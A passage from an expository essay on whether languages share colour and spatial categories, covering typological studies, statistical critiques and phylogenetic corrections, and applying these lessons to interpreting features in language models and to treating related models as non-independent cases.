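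They concluded that the hypothesis was not obviously true, not that it was false. They had looked only at two-dimensional arrangements, and the hypothesis might hold in a space with more dimensions, such as the three of colour space. But adding dimensions also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. With enough of them, all 71 pictures could be next to one another, and then any group would be unbroken, even a random one. A shared space explains something only if it has few enough dimensions to rule out some groupings.

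Another difficulty was that people could interpret the pictures in more than one way, which is less likely with colour chips. One picture shows a goldfish in a bowl of water. Some Tiriyó speakers located the fish in the water and used *hkao*, while others located it in the bowl and used a word for containment.

The evidence of order is better in parts of the space. Levinson and Meira report that Bowerman and Eric Pederson studied some 40 languages and found that scenes between full containment and support from below form a scale. A language that uses its ON word for a ring on a finger also uses it for a picture on a wall. Languages differ in how far along the scale they extend the word, but they do not skip steps.

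Later work used a method that tolerates exceptions. *Following Locations Across Languages* (Feist, 2025) describes a map of 29 pictures based on 110 spatial words from 24 languages in eleven families. Two dimensions were enough to classify 97.56% of the data correctly. Always guessing the more common answer would already have been right about 85% of the time, but the map removed 83% of the errors that such guessing would make. One dimension was roughly how high the yellow object in each picture was relative to the other object. The second was how far the other object controlled the yellow object's location, as a bowl controls the location of an apple.

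When Feist and colleagues made separate maps for individual languages, the agreement was looser. They compared 25 speakers each of Canadian English and Mandarin on 116 pictures. Both maps had a dimension running from inclusion to surface contact. The pictures' positions correlated at 0.75 on that dimension but only 0.36 on the other. At the inclusion end, the English map had pictures of things enclosed in three dimensions, such as a fish in a fishbowl, while the Mandarin map's pictures included a circle inside a rectangle. A comparison of English with Moroccan Arabic gave correlations of 0.64 and −0.355. The minus sign means little, since flipping a map leaves all its distances unchanged. Rotating a map does too, so correlations between single axes may make two maps look less alike than they are.

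Feist concludes that languages build somewhat different conceptual systems from similar parts. This supports the view that languages share the outline of a space of meanings but not its details. The shared space alone does not determine how a particular language will use it.

### Attractors

Levinson and Meira's third hypothesis was statistical. It holds that spatial relations form a coherent space with some strong attractors, any of which a particular language may lack. To look for them, they measured how differently each language treated each pair of pictures:

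D(i, j) = (N − n(i, j)) / N

Here N is the number of spatial words that speakers of the language used for the whole set of pictures, and n(i, j) is the number they used for both picture i and picture j. Tiriyó speakers used 16 words and applied two of them to both pictures 2 and 54, so D is (16 − 2)/16, or about 0.87. If no word covers both pictures, D is 1. Levinson and Meira added up the values of D from the nine languages, which came to 8.15 out of a possible 9 for this pair. They turned the totals into a map by multidimensional scaling, which puts pictures that often share a word close together.

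The formula gives more influence to languages with few spatial words. One shared word lowers D to 0.75 in a language with four words but only to about 0.94 in a language with 16. The combined map therefore reflects the broad distinctions of small vocabularies more than the fine distinctions of large ones.

The pictures formed several clusters. The IN cluster mostly showed things inside containers. An apple inside a ring and a house inside a fence were far from it, although English speakers could use "in" or "inside" for both. Another cluster combined ON with OVER, so contact between the two objects made little difference. A tree on a mountain and a man on a roof belonged to a separate cluster of things on top of something high. Pictures of one thing under or near another also clustered together.

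The unexpected cluster was a large, loose one in the middle, containing scenes of attachment: apples on a tree, papers on a spike, letters on a T-shirt and a ring in an ear. English divides these scenes between "on" and "in", and the standard list of basic spatial concepts had no category for them. Attachment may not even be purely spatial, since it depends partly on what happens when someone pulls. The cluster shows that the method could reveal a category missing from the theory being tested, but only because the booklet included pictures of attached things.

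Levinson and Meira call their work a pilot study. They used a convenience sample of unrelated languages that available researchers already worked on. The number of speakers ranged from one for Lavukaleve to 26 for Basque, and the standard of agreement depended on that number. In Basque, a word counted for a picture if more than half of the speakers used it, but in languages with three speakers or fewer, one speaker's answer was enough.

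The clusters also depended on which languages were included. Without Basque, the UNDER and NEAR cluster merged with the IN cluster. The map looked stable when the researchers added more languages, but they did not compare it with a null model, although Kay and Regier had done this for colour. One such test would be to shuffle the pictures within each language and measure how much clustering remained. Levinson and Meira therefore say only that the third hypothesis is compatible with their data.

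### Words that cover more in smaller vocabularies

The nine languages suggested an order in which spatial words develop, much like the one Berlin and Kay had proposed for colour. A language with a special word for INSIDE, for example, also has words for ON-TOP, OVER and IN. But such a list can make languages look more alike than they are, because the range of each category depends on which other words the language has. If a language's only spatial words are AT, IN and ON, then ON covers both a lamp above a table and a man on a roof. Once the language gains separate words for OVER and ON-TOP, ON covers much less. Similarly, a plural means "two or more" in a language with only singular and plural, but "three or more" in a language that also has a dual, a form used for exactly two.

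Levinson and Meira drew on Paul Kay and Chad McDaniel's 1978 revision of Berlin and Kay's theory. On the revised account, a language with few colour words has *composite categories*, each combining several neighbouring focal colours. A grue word, for example, has one focus in green and another in blue. English "on" would likewise be a composite of contact with a surface, location on top and attachment. Tiriyó has separate words for the last two.

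A word that covers both ON and OVER might simply mean "higher than", with or without contact, which would give it one general rule and fairly sharp boundaries. If it were a composite category, it would have two centres, one with contact and one without, and fuzzier edges. Both descriptions can fit the same uses of the word, but they lead to different predictions about which cases people will regard as the best examples.

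In *“Natural concepts” revisited in the spatial-topological domain*, Carstensen, Kachergis and colleagues (2019) collected those judgements for the same 71 pictures from 139 speakers of Dutch, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Spanish. The speakers named each scene, then, for every word they had used, put a large coin on its best example and smaller coins on the other pictures it fitted. Speakers of the same language generally agreed on the best examples. For 76 of 85 words, their choices were more concentrated than in at least 95% of simulations in which each speaker picked at random from the pictures they had marked as good examples.

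Speakers of different languages also agreed on best examples only slightly more than chance would predict. Carstensen and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out the combined choices were. It would be 0 if everyone chose one picture and about 6.15 if they chose all 71 equally often. The actual value was 3.70, compared with an average of 3.81 when the researchers shuffled the pictures within each language. None of 10,000 shuffles gave a value as low as the actual one, so the effect is reliable but small. Four of the seven languages are also related European ones, and speakers placed their coins on an arrangement that Levinson and Meira had designed to keep similar scenes together.

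Carstensen and colleagues then looked at broad Mandarin, Korean and Japanese words that cover both "on" and "above". The best examples of these words included scenes that English speakers chose for "above", such as a lamp over a table, and scenes they chose for "on", such as a pencil on a desk. A composite category with two centres should produce this pattern. But the researchers note that they had no clear intermediate scenes to test. Some speakers who use one word for green and blue choose a good green or a good blue as its best example and pass over the colours between them. Without similar intermediate scenes, the researchers could not tell whether the spatial words had two separate centres or one broad one.

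### Where attractors might come from

Levinson and Meira see little need to suppose that attractors are innate, though they could be. Gravity and an upright posture affect everyone, and almost any landscape has things under other things. Containers are less universal. Indigenous Australians traditionally made little use of them, apart from fairly flat trays, and languages across Australia use a single word for both IN and UNDER. It is unclear whether having many containers creates the category IN or only gives people a reason to name a distinction they already make. Either way, some of what different people share would come from the world around them, as defenders of the shared-world view would expect.

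A more formal explanation derives the regularities from the shape of the space. In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that languages tend to divide colour space in nearly the best possible way for a given number of words. In a good division, colours with the same name are similar and colours with different names are not. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the measure. The similarity of two colours falls with their distance in CIELAB, the colour space that Kay and Regier had used:

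sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 × distance(x, y)²)

It is 1 for identical colours and about one half for colours 26 units apart. The score of a division P is then

W(P) = Σ(same name) sim(x, y) + Σ(different names) (1 − sim(x, y))

where the first sum covers all pairs of chips that share a name and the second covers all the other pairs. If colour space were perfectly round, rotating a division would not change its score, so no particular hues would be favoured. The actual space is uneven. Saturated reds and yellows bulge outwards, while greens and blues are less saturated and form hollows, so some divisions score better than others.

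Regier, Kay and Khetarpal searched for the best divisions by computer. For each number of categories, they sorted the 330 chips at random, then repeatedly moved each chip to whichever category raised the score most, until nothing changed. They did this from 20 random starting points. With three, four, five or six categories, the best results closely resembled colour systems in the World Color Survey, even though the procedure had no built-in categories such as red or blue. Sometimes quite different divisions scored almost equally well, which would explain why languages with the same number of colour words do not all have the same categories.

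The account does less well with large vocabularies. When Jraissati and Douven ran it with eleven categories and compared the result with French, it produced no category for red. Its dark purple and orange categories divided most of what French speakers call *rouge*, and it had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French has no basic words for. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Even with three, the search often gave a yellow-green category instead of a red one, and these results scored only slightly lower. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria become important as vocabularies grow. *Efficient human-like semantic representations* (2018) develops a related account using information theory. It treats the colour a speaker has in mind as a region of CIELAB space, blurred to represent uncertainty in perception, and measures how much of that information a listener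 can recover from the word.

Researchers have extended the idea to space. *Spatial terms reflect near-optimal spatial categories* reports that the spatial words of nine languages divide a space of spatial similarities almost optimally. *Spatial terms across languages support near-optimal communication* acknowledges that this first test was limited, and supports the same hypothesis with stricter tests that add English and Maijɨki, a language of the Peruvian Amazon. These results support the view because they apply one principle to two very different domains. They also show that the principle is a weak constraint, since nine languages can all be close to optimal while differing on nearly every pair of scenes in the IN and ON areas.

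### Simulated speakers and real ones

*Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2010) uses a simulation to give a different account of how such regularities could arise. Each simulated population had 50 artificial agents that started with no colour words or categories. In each round, two agents saw at least two hues, and one of them had to name a hue. If it could not yet tell the hues apart, it first divided its categories more finely. The other agent guessed which hue was meant, and both then adjusted their words according to whether the guess was right. After about 10,000 rounds per agent, each population agreed almost completely on some 10 to 20 colour categories.

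Human eyes can detect smaller differences in some parts of the spectrum than in others. The researchers gave some populations this uneven sensitivity and others a uniform sensitivity equal to the human average. They grouped the populations into "worlds" of 50 and calculated D, the measure of dispersion that Kay and Regier had used. The categories of different populations were about 1.14 times as dispersed in worlds with uniform sensitivity as in worlds with human sensitivity. Dispersion in the rotated versions of the World Color Survey was also 1.14 times that in the real survey.

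The match is impressive for a model with so few ingredients, but it concerns only the amount of clustering. A world could have the right ratio and still have its clusters at the wrong hues. The agents also see only differences in hue, not in lightness or saturation. No agent starts with a category, and any two populations end up with quite different systems, so the shared limit on perception produces only a statistical universal. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, passing a language from one learner to the next in other models can turn weak individual biases into strong universals.

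Real speakers agree with each other less than these agents did. In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown (2009) analysed the answers of 2,367 people in the survey individually rather than averaging them by language. The answers fell into between three and six colour-naming patterns, or motifs, which draw on a common stock of eleven terms. The same motifs occur in unrelated languages around the world, and in most languages, different speakers use different motifs.

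These motifs complicate the idea that each language divides the space in its own way. Two speakers of the same language may divide it differently, and one of them may divide it the same way as someone on another continent. The small number of motifs suggests that something limits the possible divisions, while the variety within languages suggests that convention is too weak to make all speakers of a language use the same one. This variety is also a problem for the near-optimal account, because a listener with a different motif may misunderstand a word that works well between people who share one. Lindsey and Brown (2016) conclude that communication with these motifs is not optimal, even allowing for the number of words, because people differ in which colours they name, which terms they use and where they put the boundaries.

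### Six items on a line

A small example shows how far a shared space can be from shared categories. Suppose six items are equally spaced on a line and two learners represent them identically:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner's label | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Second learner's label | A | A | B | B | B | B |

Every item has the same nearest neighbours for both learners, so their neighbour overlap is 1, the maximum. But they label item 3 differently. Of the 15 possible pairs of items, both learners put four together (1 and 2, 4 and 5, 4 and 6, 5 and 6) and six apart, so they agree on ten. The other five pairs all involve item 3. Some agreement would arise by chance, which the adjusted Rand index, one of the measures that Jraissati and Douven use to compare divisions, corrects for. It is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for random ones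 with groups of the same sizes. For these two learners it is about 0.32.

The near-optimal account may not determine which learner has the better division. If s is the similarity between two items three steps apart, the first learner's score W exceeds the second's by 1 − 2s, so the even division is better when s is below one half and the uneven one when s is above it. When s is close to one half, the two are almost equally good, and a small difference in history or need could decide between them.

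Reports that language models represent the same inputs as neighbours are evidence about the line but not the labels. A model and a person related like these two learners would agree about which items are most alike but disagree about whether item 3 is an A. Looking for the person's boundary inside the model might not reveal this difference, because a flat boundary in a space of 70 or more dimensions can divide almost any 71 points into any two groups, and models' representations usually have far more. A researcher could therefore find one boundary in the model that matched Dutch "in" and another that matched a random selection of the pictures. To tell which division the model uses, the researcher would have to test it on scenes not used to find the boundary, especially scenes that languages classify differently.

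## The view that the investigator's categories produce the universals

Researchers who believe in a shared world and those who believe in a shared space of meanings rely on much the same studies, in which speakers describe stimuli that an investigator has chosen. Sceptics argue that these choices, and the way the investigator sorts the answers, can make languages look more alike than they are. For example, a researcher who asks people in every community to name coloured chips will collect a list of colour words from each, even where people rarely talk about colour.

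The anthropologist John Lucy made this objection in a 1997 chapter, *The Linguistics of Color*. He wrote of universals that the Berlin and Kay tradition "sets up a procedure which guarantees both their discovery and their form" (quoted in Munsell Color's *How the Munsell Book of Color Revolutionized Linguistics Part 5*).

The procedure narrows the possible answers at each step. Researchers first choose which words to study. For Berlin and Kay, a basic colour term could not have a meaning predictable from its parts or name a kind of another colour. It also had to come readily to mind and apply to almost anything, which rules out "blonde". These criteria suit English, but they exclude words that combine colour with something else, such as "roan", for a brown coat mixed with white hairs. The colour chips narrow the answers further because they differ only in colour. Finally, the researcher decides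 which English colour each word corresponds to.

Barbara Saunders and Jaap van Brakel went further in the same year, questioning whether human physiology singles out red, yellow, green and blue, and whether colour has just three dimensions. ISKO's *Colour classification in natural languages* lists them among critics who accused Berlin and Kay of imposing an abstract Western notion of colour on everyone else. If they are right, even CIELAB, the colour space in which Kay and Regier measured agreement, is one of the investigator's assumptions. But a colour space unrelated to how people see would be more likely to hide clusters than to create them, so their objection cannot easily explain Kay and Regier's result.

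### Words that also mean wet or fresh

The standard example of a word that colour chips misrepresent comes from Hanunóo, a language spoken on the Philippine island of Mindoro. Languages of the World's *Hanunoo Color Categories* reports that the anthropologist Harold Conklin found four main colour terms in the language, roughly black, white, red and green. Which word speakers choose also depends on whether a thing is wet or dry, fresh or old. Speakers use the "green" word, *malatuy*, for a shiny, wet, brown piece of newly cut bamboo.

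Suppose such a word applies to a set W of combinations of hue h, lightness l and moisture m. Because every chip is dry, a researcher can observe only

{(h, l) : (h, l, dry) ∈ W}

A researcher who looks at only one part of each word's extension would record a word that means "green" and a word that means "green or freshly cut" as the same category, because that part is the same for both.

Paul Kay has replied that words combining a colour with other properties may simply have two meanings, one of which is the colour. Levinson (2001), in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, doubts this because the same combination occurs in many languages. Ancient Greek *khloros* meant "fresh" and "moist" as well as "green", and could describe yellow fruit. Levinson argues that this happens because a comparison with leaves usually picks up more than one of their properties. If so, green and freshness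 are linked across languages in a way that tests with colour chips cannot detect. Such tests may therefore miss some universals as well as exaggerate others.

### Colour on Rossel Island

Levinson tested the standard theory on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, where most of the about 3,500 inhabitants speak Yélî Dnye, a language with no known relatives. The language has no word for "colour". To ask what colour something is, a speaker asks what its body is like, and the answer could also be about size or taste. The islanders do little painting or dyeing. They have no special colour vocabulary even for their shell money, whose 18 denominations differ largely in colour and pattern.

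Speakers describe colours mainly by comparing them to things. The words for red, *mtyemtye* and *taataa*, are each formed by repeating a name for a red parrot, and the word for white is formed by repeating the name of a white cockatoo. For green, people say "fresh tree leaves". For yellow they may mention drying banana leaves or ripe bananas, and for blue a dark fruit, the deep sea or the water in a reef passage. Many of these phrases include a word for "like". The word for "fresh" in the green phrase also means "raw" and "unripe", and one speaker insisted that it could not describe a dried-out leaf that was still green.

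Seven speakers were asked to name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey one at a time, which took each of them about two hours. None was comfortable with the task, and they often remarked that some old man would have known what to call a particular chip. On average they had no description for about 40% of the coloured chips, even though Levinson counted answers such as "not really red" as descriptions. The figure ranged from 24% to 72% across speakers. In a second session, most of them marked all the chips that their main terms covered on the full chart, as Berlin and Kay's speakers had done, and left 69% uncovered.

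These gaps contradict the assumption that every language has a small set of colour words that together cover all colours. They also contradict the idea of composite categories, under which a language with words only for black, white and red should use "black" for green and blue too. Levinson pressed speakers to apply their word for black to dark greens and blues, but they refused. On average they used it for 13 chips, compared with 65 for the green phrase. Levinson suggests that improvised phrases restrict the range of the established words, even though few people agree on the phrases.

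The study also gave the standard theory some support. White had the most settled name, followed by black, red, green, yellow and blue, the order Berlin and Kay had proposed.

The number of basic colour terms in Yélî Dnye depends on the criterion for counting them. If basic terms must have the same grammatical form, the language has terms for white, black, red and dark red. If speakers must agree on when to use them, it has terms for white, black and green. *Symmetry in category systems across languages*, a 2026 analysis of the World Color Survey, counts a term if at least 60% of a language's speakers used it for at least one chip. Applied to Levinson's seven speakers, this rule would count the words for white and black and the phrase for green, but no word for red, because the speakers' answers were divided among different words for red. Levinson expects that researchers in the survey's tradition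 would count white, black and red.

The sample was small, included only one woman, and was better educated than most islanders. Several spoke good English, which might have encouraged them to name colours as English speakers do, but none used an English colour word. Levinson also checked that all of them had normal colour vision, which the World Color Survey did not do.

Other languages have similar gaps. Levinson cites a study in which English speakers named 95% of 65 chips and speakers of Setswana, in southern Africa, named only 25%. Lindsey and colleagues found that Hadza speakers left many chips unnamed. Kay had suggested the Rossel study. He and Luisa Maffi later revised the theory to allow for languages in which colour vocabulary is still emerging.

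Lucy's objection is only partly borne out. The naming task allowed speakers to leave parts of the colour space unnamed, and they did. The problem came from assuming beforehand that every language covers the whole space. Levinson accepts that human vision partly constrains colour words, but thinks vision alone does not produce a colour vocabulary: "it takes a culture of color to make a color terminology worthwhile".

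### A boundary inside English green

The Berinmo, another people of Papua New Guinea, have five colour terms, all of which come from the names of things. According to Jules Davidoff, quoted by ISKO, the red term is the name of a berry, and two others distinguish edible leaves from inedible ones. Jraissati and Douven describe one category that covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another that covers yellow, orange and part of green. The boundary between these two runs through the middle of English green.

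Berinmo doesn't separate green from blue, but it has a colour boundary that English lacks. Davidoff, Debi Roberson and Ian Davies used this difference to test whether the English division is the natural one. If they had tested only the boundary between green and blue, Berinmo speakers could have seemed merely to lack a distinction, so they also tested the Berinmo boundary, where English speakers should be at a disadvantage. Each group remembered colours better across its own language's boundary, whereas a universal boundary between green and blue should have helped both.

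The result shows that a boundary that matters in English need not matter to everyone, but it is weaker evidence about how colours look. A person who remembers a colour by its name will have an advantage when the two choices have different names, even if they look no easier to tell apart. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, a review, links the effect of colour names directly to people's use of words in the task. It also describes a comparison of speakers of English and Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, which found that having two names for two colours makes people exaggerate the distance between them. This complicates the idea of a shared space with different boundaries, because researchers often map that space using similarity judgements, which may already reflect the boundaries.

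### What statistics can remove

Kay and Regier's test against randomly rotated vocabularies was a direct reply to Lucy, because the researchers no longer had to judge by eye whether two categories matched. But the data still came from the same chips, so the test could not recover meanings that the chips left out.

Researchers also had to decide how to represent a word. Kay and Regier used only a term's average colour. Lindsey and Brown objected in 2006 that this cannot distinguish a word centred on turquoise from a word for green that also covers some blues. They instead compared complete maps of the chips that speakers gave each name, measuring similarity by correlation. Gerhard Jäger later looked for the smallest set of patterns that would account for most of the survey's maps and found 15, compared with the 11 categories that Berlin and Kay had identified by eye.

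Vejdemo-Johansson, Vejdemo and Ek (2014), in *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, found that the choice of similarity measure can also distort the results. Amuzgo, a language of Mexico, has separate words for green, blue-green and purple, with sharp boundaries between them. When similarity is measured by correlation, the word for green comes out closer to the word for purple than to the word for blue-green.

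The reason is clear in a simplified case. If one word covers a of the n chips, another covers b, and they have no chips in common, their correlation is

r = −√(ab / ((n − a)(n − b)))

The formula uses the sizes of the two categories but not their positions. With 330 chips, a green word that covers 50 would have a correlation of −0.16 with a neighbouring category of 40 chips and −0.11 with a distant category of 20. The distant category would count as more similar only because it is smaller. A statistical test removes one of the investigator's judgements but depends on others, such as what to count as similar. The case for clustering is stronger because it does not depend on a single measure, but the number of universal categories remains uncertain.

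### Who chooses the best example

Another reply to Lucy relies on the best examples of each colour term, which speakers themselves choose. On this account, a Berinmo term and an English term can belong to the same universal category if their best examples coincide, even if the terms cover different colours. Sceptics answered that the chart itself makes some colours stand out, partly because its chips differ in saturation. Levinson cites a study that removed these differences and got the same results.

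On Rossel Island, most of the best examples of black, white, red and yellow were close to the proposed universal ones, but speakers disagreed about green and blue. People who used the same green phrase chose best examples up to four chips apart, and the choices for blue were up to seven chips apart. The results also depended on how Levinson asked. When speakers named chips one at a time, they called some of them "really" the colour of fresh leaves. These chips were darker than the best examples the same speakers pointed to on the chart, and closer to the dark, glossy leaves of the rainforest.

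Levinson suspects that the chart draws people towards lighter colours, away from the boundaries with other hues. If perception alone fixed the best examples, improvised phrases and established words should share them. Levinson concludes that people who talk to one another have to settle on a best example by convention, although they tend to choose colours that stand out perceptually. Best examples are therefore good evidence for some colours, but they do not show that speakers have all the categories before they have words for them.

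### Comparison without shared categories

Haspelmath (2020), in *General linguistics must be based on universals (or nonconventional aspects of language)*, rejects some sceptics' inference that if every language has its own categories, comparison must distort them. Haspelmath distinguishes the categories that a language's own contrasts define from *comparative concepts*, which a researcher defines to compare languages. A comparative concept need not correspond to a word or category in any of the languages compared.

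One of Haspelmath's examples is verbs of motion. German *fahren* looks like English "drive", and *gehen* looks like "go", but neither pair matches:

| Way of travelling | *drive* | *go* | *fahren* | *gehen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By car | yes | yes | yes | no |
| As a passenger on a train | no | yes | yes | no |
| On foot | no | yes | no | yes |

The rows let a researcher compare the four verbs exactly, although neither language needs a separate verb for each row. The researcher could add more rows without claiming that they exist in anyone's mind.

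This works only if the researcher applies the same definition to every language. If "subject" meant one thing in English and another in Icelandic, a finding about subjects in both would partly reflect how the researcher used the word. Haspelmath therefore wants definitions that are based on sounds and meanings and do not depend on any one language's grammar. A possessive construction, for example, is one that expresses ownership, kinship or the relation of a part to a whole. Haspelmath compares concepts defined this way to the types of cloud that meteorologists define, and contrasts them with chemical elements, which exist as kinds whether or not anyone studies them.

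On this account, a universal can be real even though the investigator made up the categories. If most languages have one word that covers two particular color chips, that is a fact about those languages, whoever chose the chips. But it does not follow that their speakers have the investigator's category. Haspelmath prefers to explain universals by the needs of language users, such as the need to mark meanings that listeners would not otherwise expect.

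Whether a comparative concept is good enough depends on the question. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* uses an older survey of "life-forms", broad classes of plants and animals. Critics say that the notion does not apply across languages and leaves out other broad classes that matter to people. The 2026 paper acknowledges this criticism but tests only whether languages tend to have an even or odd number of such terms, and it finds no tendency either way. The criticism does not seem to undermine that result, though it would be a much stronger objection to a claim that all peoples think in terms of life-forms.

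Haspelmath's proposal is easiest to follow for colours and sounds, which instruments can measure. For politeness or justice, the researcher has to define the comparison in words, and those words come from some language.

### Definitions instead of chips

Anna Wierzbicka explains every meaning in a small set of simple words, such as "see" and "like", which she believes have exact equivalents in all languages. In *There are no “color universals” but there are universals of visual semantics*, Wierzbicka (2005) uses evidence from Australian languages, Polish and Russian to argue that seeing is a universal concept but colour is not. Her method can then explain words for how things look by comparison with familiar things. A definition in this style might give the meaning of the Rossel phrase for green as roughly "when people see this, they can think of new leaves".

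The method suits a language that has no word for colour and often describes things by saying what they are like. Its definitions can also include freshness, which researchers cannot test with the colour chips. But the method still assumes that the meanings of the words in its definitions are universal, and a researcher has to establish for each language that "see" and "like" have equivalents.

Typologists object that the method does not control reference, meaning which things a word applies to. Two people could accept the same definition and apply it to different colours, much as the Rossel speakers chose different best examples for the same phrase about fresh leaves. If two linguists define a word differently, the definitions alone do not show which one fits how speakers use it.

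Levinson and Meira argue that a grid piloted by experienced fieldworkers is sounder than the alternatives. A pilot lets speakers reject a stimulus or interpret it in a way the researcher didn't expect, and other researchers can repeat the test with the same materials. But even a well-piloted grid can't reveal a distinction based on a property it holds constant. Definitions can suggest distinctions to add, such as wet versus dry, which the researcher can test by asking speakers about wet and dry things of the same colour.

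### Labels on features

The English label a researcher gives to a feature in a language model is a comparative concept until someone checks the feature's extension. The label helps researchers find the feature again and compare it with others, but it is not evidence that the model groups things as English speakers do.

Suppose a feature is strongest on passages about lawns and limes, and a researcher labels it "green". The feature might track the colour, freshness or the word "green" itself. Four short passages would separate these possibilities:

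| Passage | Green in colour | Fresh or unseasoned | Contains "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emerald in an antique ring | yes | no | no |
| Brown bamboo, cut this morning | no | yes | no |
| A stack of green timber, too damp to burn | no | yes | yes |
| An old green door | yes | no | yes |

If the feature tracks the colour, it should activate strongly on the passages about the emerald and the door but weakly on those about the bamboo and the timber. A real test would need many passages of each kind, including some in other languages. This is the same precaution as adding wet objects to a set of dry colour chips.

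Even a complete extension might not settle what the feature represents. If the feature was strong on all four passages, it might mean "green or fresh", or it might mean "green" and respond to fresh things by mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises this disjunction problem and suggests looking at how the model uses the representation for more evidence. The researcher could artificially increase the feature's strength and see whether the model becomes more likely to write about colour or about freshness. The Rossel speaker volunteered this kind of evidence by insisting that a dried leaf was no longer "fresh", but with a model, the researcher has to think of such test cases.

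Labels can also make models appear to agree. Two features that respond to different things may both get the label "green" if the passages that activate them most strongly happen to be similar, because the researcher chooses both labels from the same vocabulary. Filters can have an effect similar to Berlin and Kay's criteria for basic colour terms. Lan and colleagues discard matched features whose top tokens share no keyword. This removes many accidental matches, but it could also remove a grouping that both models have and no single word describes.

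## Whether models count as independent cases

A feature that matches across ten models is stronger evidence than one that matches across two, but only if the models developed it independently. Typologists face the same problem with languages, and their attempts to correct for it show how much the results can change.

### Galton's problem

In anthropology, Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that societies often share a custom because they share a history, so counting societies exaggerates how many times the custom arose. Typologists call this *Galton's problem*. For example, a feature that Spanish and Italian both inherited from Latin developed only once. Contact between languages has a similar effect and can be harder to detect. The bilingual Tsimane' speakers who separate green from blue follow the Spanish distinction but use Tsimane' words, so a researcher who looked only for borrowed words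 would miss the Spanish influence.

Shared history can also make two unrelated properties seem connected. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2025) discusses a 2007 finding that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong across the world's languages, but languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some it reverses. A researcher who treated every language as a separate case would count the same few regional coincidences hundreds of times.

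### Sampling unrelated languages

*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes four decades of attempts to solve this problem by comparing only languages that have no connection with each other. In the 1980s Revere Perkins built a sample of 50 languages, with at most one from each major family grouping and at most one from each cultural area. Even so, three of the 50 (Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai) may be distantly related, though linguists disagree about this.

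In 1989 Matthew Dryer proposed dividing the world into five large areas and accepting a pattern only if it held in all of them. If each area were equally likely to favour either of two word orders, all five would favour the predicted one by chance one time in 32. This calculation assumes that the areas are independent, but Dryer acknowledged that they might not be, since very old inheritance or contact could have made the whole world a single linguistic area.

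Stricter sampling also leaves fewer languages to study. Bickel's *Beyond universals* reproduces a rough estimate by Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson that a researcher must examine at least 500 independent languages before concluding that something missing from all of them is impossible. The World Atlas of Language Structures covers only 212 families, and even separate families may not be fully independent.

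Biologists, who face the same problem with related species, eventually began keeping all the species and using a family tree to work out how much similarity to expect from common descent. Macklin-Cordes and Round urge typologists to do the same, because sampling discards most of the data and still does not make the remaining languages independent.

### A test of 191 universals

Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues applied this approach to grammar on a large scale in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025). They started with an archive of more than 2,000 proposed universals and kept those they could test with Grambank, a database of grammatical features. This gave them 191 claims of the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". One is that languages that put nouns before numerals also put nouns before adjectives. According to the Max Planck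 Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025), the tests covered more than 1,700 languages.

| Analysis | Universals supported, out of 191 |
|---|---|
| No controls | 174 |
| Controls for ancestry and geography | 89 |
| Same controls, plus a test of co-evolution | 60 |

In their first analysis, Verkerk and colleagues treated each language as a separate case and tested whether languages with one feature were more likely to have the other. In the second, they also accounted for each language's geographic location and its position on a family tree of the world's languages. Because nobody knows the true tree, they repeated this analysis on 100 versions of the tree.

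The third analysis looked at how features change over time. Suppose an ancestral language put nouns before both numerals and adjectives, and its 40 descendants kept both orders. A simple count would give 40 languages that fit the universal, although they had only inherited the two orders together. The evidence is much better if languages in several families changed one order and then tended to change the other to match. Verkerk and colleagues compared a model in which the two features change independently with one in which a change in either depends on the state of the other. The second model was clearly better for 60 universals.

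Allowing for history therefore removed about half of the universals that had seemed to hold, and about two thirds of the original 191 ultimately failed. The 60 that passed have support that a count of languages could not provide, because the predicted patterns evolved repeatedly in different families and regions. The corrections also depend on how researchers represent ancestry. When Verkerk and colleagues replaced the tree with a simpler control for language family, 67 of the 89 universals from the second analysis still held.

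These results cover only grammar. Grambank has no data on meaning, so Verkerk and colleagues excluded universals about meaning. The figure of "about a third" is therefore not an estimate of how many colour or spatial universals would pass a similar test.

The size and geographical bias of the original sample were not related to whether a universal held up. Many of the best-supported universals date from the 1960s and 1970s, when linguists often worked with small samples drawn mainly from Europe and Asia. By the same reasoning, a claim about features may be true even if researchers first found those features in a few closely related models. Researchers would have to test the claim again in a way that allows for the models' history.

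### How models are related

Language models can be related in several ways. Many developers start from an existing model and train it further, so the new model inherits most of what the old one learned. Others start from scratch but use much the same web pages, often from a public collection called Common Crawl. Most also use the same design, the transformer. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that newer models learn partly from the output of older ones. Developers sometimes use this output deliberately and sometimes cannot filter it out of the text they collect.

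Further training resembles descent, while shared text and borrowed output are more like contact. But companies often keep the details secret, so researchers may have to infer a model's relatives from its behaviour. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave each model 128 fragments of text and had it continue each one 32 times. A fragment plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations play the part of the gene's variants. The similarity of two models is

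S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

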